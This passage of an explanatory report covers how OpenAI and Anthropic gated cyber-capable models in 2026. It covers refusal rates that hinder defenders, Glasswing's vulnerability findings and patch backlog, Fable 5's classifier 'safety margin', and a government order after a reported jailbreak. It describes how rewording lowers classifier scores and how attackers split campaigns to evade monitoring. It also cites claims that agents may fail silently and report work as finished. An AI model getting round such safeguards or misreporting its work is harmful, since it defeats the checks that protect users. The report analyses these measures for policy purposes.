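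| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse them. A security team that joined Blue to get exploits could be disappointed. But the test covers only the most sensitive work, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday tasks such as reviewing code. It also measures whether a model responds, not whether the response is correct. OpenAI gave no matching figure for how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses plainly malicious requests, which would show whether the model still distinguishes them from the requests in this test.

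One of the published prompts is a request for a complete program that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored secrets and reads the browser's login cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complies. Both a thief and a tester hired to simulate an intrusion might need such a program. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would still block credential theft for members of Trusted Access. At the Red tier, the restriction depends much more on whose computer the user is working on, which isn't stated in the prompt.

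### What defenders lose without verification

By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Two studies show more clearly which work the refusals affect.

In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer to resist attack). They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. When students used these words and said they had permission, the models refused half the time.

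Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The researchers counted refusals automatically by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague answers as refusals. Three of them checked the count by labelling 200 responses by hand. They found refusals in 35% of these, whereas the automatic method found them in 50%. Refusals were much more common in this sample than in the full set, so it can't be used to correct the overall rate of 12.2%, but it shows that the automatic method makes many mistakes.

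Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more harm when an AI agent defends a system on its own. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the task by hand, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing and may even report the work as finished. The agent's instructions would also normally include a statement that it has permission to investigate threats, and statements of that kind made refusals more common in the competition.

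Newer models seem to handle investigations much better. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the records of a simulated company that had suffered a defaced website and a ransomware attack, and asked what had happened. They ran each of 31 questions three times. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in none of the 93 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in five.

The researchers also gave the models 39 capture-the-flag challenges, again three times each. Fable refused all 117 attempts. Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11. GPT-5.5, an older model, refused seven and solved 94.1% of the challenges. These challenges involve attacking prepared targets, so refusing them is not the same as refusing defensive work. But people learn penetration testing on such challenges, and a student using Sol would have got little help.

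Kassianik and colleagues ended each attempt at the first refusal, while a person might have tried again. They also tested the GPT-5.6 models twice, before and after their account passed the first level of OpenAI's verification, but they don't specify in their results tables which run each figure comes from. If Sol's 106 refusals came from the verified account, basic verification did little to prevent refusals for this kind of practice.

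Together, the studies suggest that the default level of access now hinders defenders little when they read logs or investigate an attack after the fact, but more when they need to prove that a flaw is exploitable or rehearse an intrusion.

### What an identity check can establish

An attacker could steal an approved defender's account or buy access from its owner. A hardware key makes theft much harder, because a stolen password is no longer enough, but it doesn't stop an owner from lending or selling the account. Requiring a photo of an identity document wouldn't stop every impostor either. A state intelligence service can issue its operators genuine documents, and the operators behind GTG-1002 were already claiming to work for real security companies.

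*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence, such as passports, bank relationships and verified addresses. More documents make a false identity harder to construct and give the authorities someone to hold responsible, though they don't make a person more trustworthy. This deters people who live where the police might pursue them, but does much less against a group that its own government protects.

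The proposal also distinguishes having a valid identity from being eligible for a particular kind of access. Someone can be who they claim to be and still have no right to test a hospital's network. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access would require more confidence about who a user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

Insiders can also misuse access, and identity checks don't catch them because they are who they say they are. When OpenAI approves a company's whole team, it relies on that company to have hired trustworthy people. Suppose 5,000 people have access and one in 1,000 misuses it. Each of those five people could use a model that refuses very little, and attacks don't need many participants. The background checks that *Asymmetry by Design* recommends would help, but they can't predict what an employee will do next year.

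OpenAI protects against both problems mainly by continuing to monitor people after it approves them. This is harder than monitoring the public, because penetration testers routinely ask for exploits.

Monitoring would be more informative if OpenAI knew in advance which systems each member was allowed to test, because it could then look for work on any other target. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for consultancies and security companies that use the models on behalf of clients. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include an agreed testing scope, logging and human oversight, and the client never receives direct access to the model. A company that bought access for its own staff could also agree on a scope, but an independent researcher looking for flaws in widely used software often can't list every target beforehand.

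### Customers whose data OpenAI does not keep

OpenAI agrees not to retain data from some business customers, who often have good reason to want this. A bank's conversation about its own unpatched flaws would be valuable to an attacker who broke into OpenAI. But without a record, investigators can't reconstruct a campaign that someone has spread over many harmless-looking requests.

OpenAI warned in April that GPT-5.4-Cyber might come with limits for these customers. It was especially concerned about people who use its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not see the user, their systems or the purpose of a request. In August, however, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that Blue and Red were available through Amazon's cloud service. This makes Daybreak more convenient for companies that already keep their systems there, but it also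 makes it more important to establish who watches for misuse.

Limited retention is a possible compromise. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud service has a 60-day monitoring tier for certain models with dual-use abilities, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A developer could require such a period for access to its most permissive models. Customers who couldn't accept this would have to use a more restricted model, even if they were honest.

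### Who counts as a defender

OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It intends to rely on objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported.

This describes the basic identity check fairly well, but not the higher tiers. Willison pointed out that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in another application form. He saw little difference between this and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners. In its April announcement, OpenAI invited members who would "further authenticate themselves as legitimate cyber defenders" to express interest, but did not state what would qualify them. The programme was much larger than Anthropic's, which then covered about 40 organisations, but OpenAI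 still chose the members of the top tier.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 of the first organisations to sign up. Eight were banks or other financial firms, and most of the rest were technology and security companies. They protect a great many people, but they are the ones most able to pay for good security without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI's expansion plan of 30 April included hospitals, school districts and water utilities as well as large companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A week later, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), it promised Daybreak Blue to every verified US federal, state, local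 or tribal government body, though these bodies have to request Red separately.

The order of these expansions favoured the United States and its allies. The subsidies started in the United States, and the April plan referred to the "US and its allies". OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, and bodies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. The access has been useful in Europe. In a European review of 27 software projects, which used models from OpenAI and others, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

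A researcher in Kenya or Brazil can still apply as an individual, but one without a well-known employer, or with documents that a verification company finds hard to check, has less to offer as proof. Yet these researchers' bug reports protect the same software that American banks use. Judging requests by content, as Linder and colleagues propose, would avoid this unfairness because everyone would get the same answer, but it would bring back the problem of telling a tester from an intruder. A better remedy might be for an independent body to vet researchers under published rules and hear appeals, so that several AI companies could accept its decision.

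OpenAI says that by September 2026 thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. In its announcements of the programme, it doesn't report how many people applied or how many it turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether qualified researchers are missing out. It also doesn't report how many approved users it later caught misusing the models. Outsiders can't tell whether the checks keep attackers out without that number, and even it would include only the misuse that OpenAI had noticed.

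## Claude Mythos Preview, a general model withheld from the public

OpenAI's trusted-access programme gives verified defenders extra cyber help, mostly from models that the public can also use. Anthropic was stricter with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it published a system card describing the model's capabilities but withheld the model from the public.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that also writes software, operates computers and assists with research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cyber skills as the main reason for withholding it, and notes that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

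Selected organisations received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners. Six were technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business), and three were security or networking companies (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

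Anthropic monitors the partners with classifiers that sort risky activity into three categories. The first covers work that is almost never benign, such as writing computer worms. The second covers work like exploit development, which has legitimate uses but could do great harm. The third covers everyday tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocks none of these for partners because it has vetted them. In a public model with similar skills, it planned to block the first category and much of the second.

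### The flaws Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it work without further help. Many copies of the model searched different parts of the program, and another copy discarded reports of trivial bugs.

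The researchers say the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and let an attacker crash machines over a network. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and, without human help, wrote an exploit that gave full control of a server.

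The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) checked the flaw's age against OpenBSD's public records and found the fix, dated 25 March, in code that was 27 years old.

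*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to write exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a benchmark that Anthropic built from the same flaws.

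That comparison makes the model look somewhat more dangerous to Firefox users than it was. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, and nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two bugs, so its improvement did not depend on them.

The researchers also report that the model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them that way, even after several thousand scans. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary account take over a Linux machine. In one outside test, it failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches.

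Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more high- or critical-severity flaws, but outsiders could check very few of them in April. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of its unpublished reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

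Anthropic hired security professionals, who had reviewed 198 reports by the launch. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of the reports and were within one level of it on 98%.

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. The reviewers had downgraded about 31% of the real flaws, whereas in a smaller sample in April they had disagreed with the model in only 11% of cases. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The model was good at recognising a real flaw but often overrated its severity, so the April claim of "thousands" depended on inflated severity ratings.

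### Why Anthropic did not remove the skill

Anthropic says that it never trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues write that the skill "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting software flaws.

The library website shows why the two are hard to separate. A model has to notice the missing check to fix the site, and it has to try to open another member's page to test the fix. A model that couldn't reason this way would be a worse programmer and would probably write more software with the same mistake.

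The abilities to find flaws and to exploit them can still develop at different speeds. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but almost useless at exploiting them, which would be convenient for defenders. But Anthropic describes no way to keep a stronger model from becoming good at exploitation too. It also reports no experiment in which it tried to remove that skill and measured what else the model lost, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

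Removing only the ability to write exploits would also hurt defenders. If the researchers had only read FreeBSD's code, they might have assumed that the operating system's usual protections made the flaw harmless. Only the model's working exploit showed them that those protections didn't apply.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with filters around it, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

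### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company's network. The attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

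A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of the gain, since two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI's results are still more informative than OpenAI's passes on its own range, because AISI reports how many attempts succeeded.

The model also succeeded on 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. It initially failed on a second range, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Anthropic says that by 22 May AISI had reported that the model could finish both ranges.

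The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The best evidence about hardened targets therefore still comes from Anthropic, particularly its report that the model wrote exploits for operating systems with all their defences switched on.

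### The case for a head start

Anthropic's argument for withholding the model depends on timing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Defenders who get such a model first can use the interval to find flaws in their software, and if they also fix those flaws in time, attackers will have fewer to exploit.

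Carlini and colleagues add that defenders should eventually benefit more than attackers from models like this. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge amounts of random data. Fuzzers also worried security experts at first, and did help attackers, but are now a standard tool for defenders. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer that finds a crash doesn't write the exploit.

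Defenders had only months to benefit from having Mythos Preview to themselves. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began and three months after Anthropic's prediction. Astra came with restrictions on its cyber skills, so it was not the rival without safeguards that Anthropic had feared.

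After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, for a combined total of more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

By October, the reported total was far higher. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity.

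The partners' figure comes from 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. Glasswing had grown to about 200 members by June, so Anthropic's estimate would be roughly right if the other members found nearly as many flaws each. But organisations that found more flaws may have been more willing to answer the survey.

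These figures don't show how many of the flaws partners would have found with a publicly available model. Carlini and colleagues thought companies new to this kind of search could find "many hundreds" of flaws with the models already on sale. A fair test would have given two groups of engineers the same code and budget, with one group using Opus 4.6 and the other using Mythos Preview.

### The patching bottleneck

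The weakest part of Anthropic's argument is the assumption that fixes can keep up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and what has happened to them since. These were the totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
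| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The totals include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%. Anthropic said then that the number was low because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, some patches might have gone unannounced, and maintainers had too much work.

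The first reason no longer explains the older reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, gives the dashboard's count on 22 May as 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects. Even if all 629 of November's patches were for flaws in that group, 967 of those flaws still had no known fix more than five months later. Some may have been duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches, but many real flaws probably remained unpatched.

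Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, took two weeks on average to patch each serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The outside firms would also need almost three years to review the rest of the list at their average pace since April, about 900 findings a month.

Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Glasswing had reported over 9,300 patches by October, far fewer than the 33,000 high or critical flaws and the roughly 135,000 flaws of all kinds. Finding flaws had become easy, but patching lagged because it still took people's time.

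A model like this can also speed up attacks on people who haven't yet installed a patch. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. In one example, this took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

Glasswing makes a library safer if it installs website updates promptly, but a library that waits six months may be less safe than before, because the patch reveals a flaw that attackers might never have found. The value of the head start therefore also depends on people who have never used the model, such as the staff who install updates in schools and town halls.

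### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

In March, before it announced the model, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post that called it far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% after Fortune reported on the model. The claim was good publicity for Anthropic, whether or not it was accurate.

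In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. If he is right about other models, Anthropic's argument fails, because attackers could already have used those models and defenders had no head start.

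Other critics reported that cheaper models found the same showcase bugs when shown the relevant code. Anthropic concedes part of this. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent company had used Opus 4.6, with human guidance, to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they describe public models as already very good at finding vulnerabilities.

But someone who shows a model the relevant code has already done much of the searching. The FreeBSD flaw was among hundreds of files and went unnoticed for 17 years. A model that recognises the flaw in a short extract may also report flaws in harmless extracts, and a defender with thousands of files would then have to check every false alarm. To settle the question, testers would have to give several models the same whole programs and count both the real flaws they find and the false alarms.

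Anthropic's claim about exploits is better supported than its claim about finding flaws. AISI found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of other models on long attacks, and Schneier's objection concerns finding flaws. Willison thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified, though he recognised that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compared the decision to withhold the model to OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He thought Anthropic had the stronger case because it could point to actual exploits, while OpenAI had only a general worry.

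The most detailed criticism came in November, when Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That was about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers were known to have exploited only two of them. He also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and nearly eight times as many duplicates.

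Some of these comparisons are unfair to Anthropic. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. His count of CVE entries probably leaves out many flaws that partners found in their own products. The low number of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret, because Glasswing is supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

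Garrity's doubts about the fixes are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches, while the ledger shows 217, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of what Anthropic reported. He also questioned how 94.2% of reviewed findings could be real when so many were duplicates. Anthropic answers that it counts a flaw as real even if someone else reported it first or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The percentage therefore measures how often the model correctly identifies a flaw, whether or not the report is useful to the maintainer.

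Maintainers have had mixed experiences. Around the time of the launch, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said that many AI-written reports were "really good" but took him hours a day, according to Willison. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity adds that the other nine were still undecided.

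One project can't establish an overall error rate, and curl may contain fewer serious flaws than most because experts have searched it so often. But the result shows what can happen when outside firms don't filter the reports first. On 8 October, Anthropic acknowledged that its capacity to check findings was the bottleneck and launched a scanner that lets maintainers request and assess findings themselves. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Maintainers get information sooner this way, but they also have to check the findings, which is the slowest part of the work and which they have the least time to do.

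### Large firms first, then wider access

Critics also objected that Anthropic served large firms first. Ten of the 11 launch partners were big companies, and the eleventh was the Linux Foundation. Several of the companies sell security products, so early access could help them commercially as well as protect their customers. Anthropic promised $100 million in credit for using its own model and $4 million in cash for open-source groups.

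Starting with these companies makes sense because when Apple, Google or Microsoft fixes a flaw, the fix protects billions of people outside Glasswing. A small hospital, for example, benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. But the hospital also runs specialised software from small suppliers and may have set up its network badly, and giving Microsoft early access doesn't help with either. Willison, who was not a partner, considered the delay a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams more time.

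Anthropic partly answered the objection in June by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible if places are scarce, but it still favours organisations with many customers. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the best tools eventually.

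On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its weaker models. The new programme has three tiers, all of which give access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and is open to open-source maintainers and to researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before. The Red Team tier adds authorised penetration tests but accepts only organisations.

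The Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members will join, removes almost all restrictions. Anthropic reserves it for a few organisations that may test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and vets each one together with the US government. Because Glasswing has members in many countries, the US government now helps decide whether a foreign bank or electricity company can use Anthropic's strongest tools to test its own defences.

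## Claude Fable 5, a public release halted by a government order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it had no safeguards strong enough for public use. By June Anthropic believed it had them, and on 9 June it publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Three days later, an order from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, and it stayed off until 1 July.

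### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block most advanced cyber work. Mythos 5 has no such blocks, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it for security work. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens the model read and $50 for every million it wrote, under half of what Mythos Preview cost.

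Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8, its best public model until then, but only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. The public was therefore getting a model with slightly stronger hacking skills than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to sell in April, and the safeguards had to prevent users from accessing those skills.

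When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic handles most requests about biology and chemistry the same way. OpenAI had mostly switched whole accounts, rather than single requests, to its weaker model.

At launch, Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all customers, most of whom presumably do no security work. Kassianik and colleagues' capture-the-flag tests suggest that a penetration tester would see it far more often.

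In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, whereas OpenAI's red-teamers had found six in 1,375 hours against the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures suggest that Fable 5 was harder to break, but they can't show by how much because the two companies used different testers and rules.

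The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic described breaking its safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It uses the records to study jailbreaks and to find attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on them and logs every time an employee looks at them. Anthropic admits that the change hurt its relations with customers. OpenAI had let businesses keep their no-retention agreements but blocked more of their requests.

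### What Fable 5 blocks

After the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not stop.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
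| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, reading logs, analysing malware | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The library developer could ask Fable 5 to add the missing check to her website. If she asked it to search the program for similar mistakes, either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 might answer. Fable 5 would not write her an exploit. Proving her identity would not have helped in June, because only Glasswing partners could get Mythos 5 for this kind of work.

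Anthropic's line between the two dual-use classes depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that any good model would find, since defenders need that help and attackers can get it elsewhere. It wants to block help with finding flaws that normally take a top expert to find. This makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. A classifier can check the answer as well as the question, but it would then have to determine whether a weaker model could have given the same answer.

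### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and only requests above 80 would really help an attacker. If Anthropic blocked only requests above 80, rewording that lowered a score by 15 points would let through a request that would otherwise score 90. If it blocks everything above 50, the same rewording lets through only requests that would otherwise score 65 or less, none of which would really help the attacker.

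As a result, honest users lose everything between 50 and 80. Anthropic said it expected this to frustrate them and accepted the tradeoff so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

A wide margin helps only against tricks that lower scores by a limited amount. A trick that lowered them by 40 points would let through the request that should have scored 90. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which stay inside the margin, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks. The margin also does little against attackers who split up a campaign, as GTG-1002's operators did, so Anthropic relies on its 30 days of records to catch them.

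The margin also makes reports of jailbreaks harder to interpret. Because Fable 5 blocks so much harmless work, someone can truthfully say they got past its safeguards after getting only help that other models provide without restriction. Anthropic says this happened in June.

### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

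Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The Anthropic source also said the conversations with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, came after officials had announced they would impose export rules.

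The written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

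Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company.

### What the government and Amazon said

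David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes parts of the post. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Amodei refused, that the administration then acted "reluctantly", and that it wanted the model back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

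A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Sacks denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes".

Amazon said publicly that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it doesn't share the details. It did not confirm what its researchers had found or say how serious they thought it was. Its wording suggests that the government approached it first. An unnamed source told Politico the same, but Axios' sources said that Amazon had called the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a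 ban.

Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The suspicion, if well founded, would help explain the speed of the order, but the administration did not make that case publicly.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, says the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and called the flaws described there minor and already known. Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the problem small and did not withdraw the model voluntarily, but they disagree about whether officials had told it enough to justify a withdrawal.

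Anthropic, a party to the dispute, showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She is the only named outsider known to have read it. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the model had only given the kind of help defenders need.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives sent the Commerce Department twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members understood that the department had used an "is informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs a licence, under a rule about military intelligence uses abroad. They asked what facts supported applying that rule and whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns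 and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

### The return in two steps

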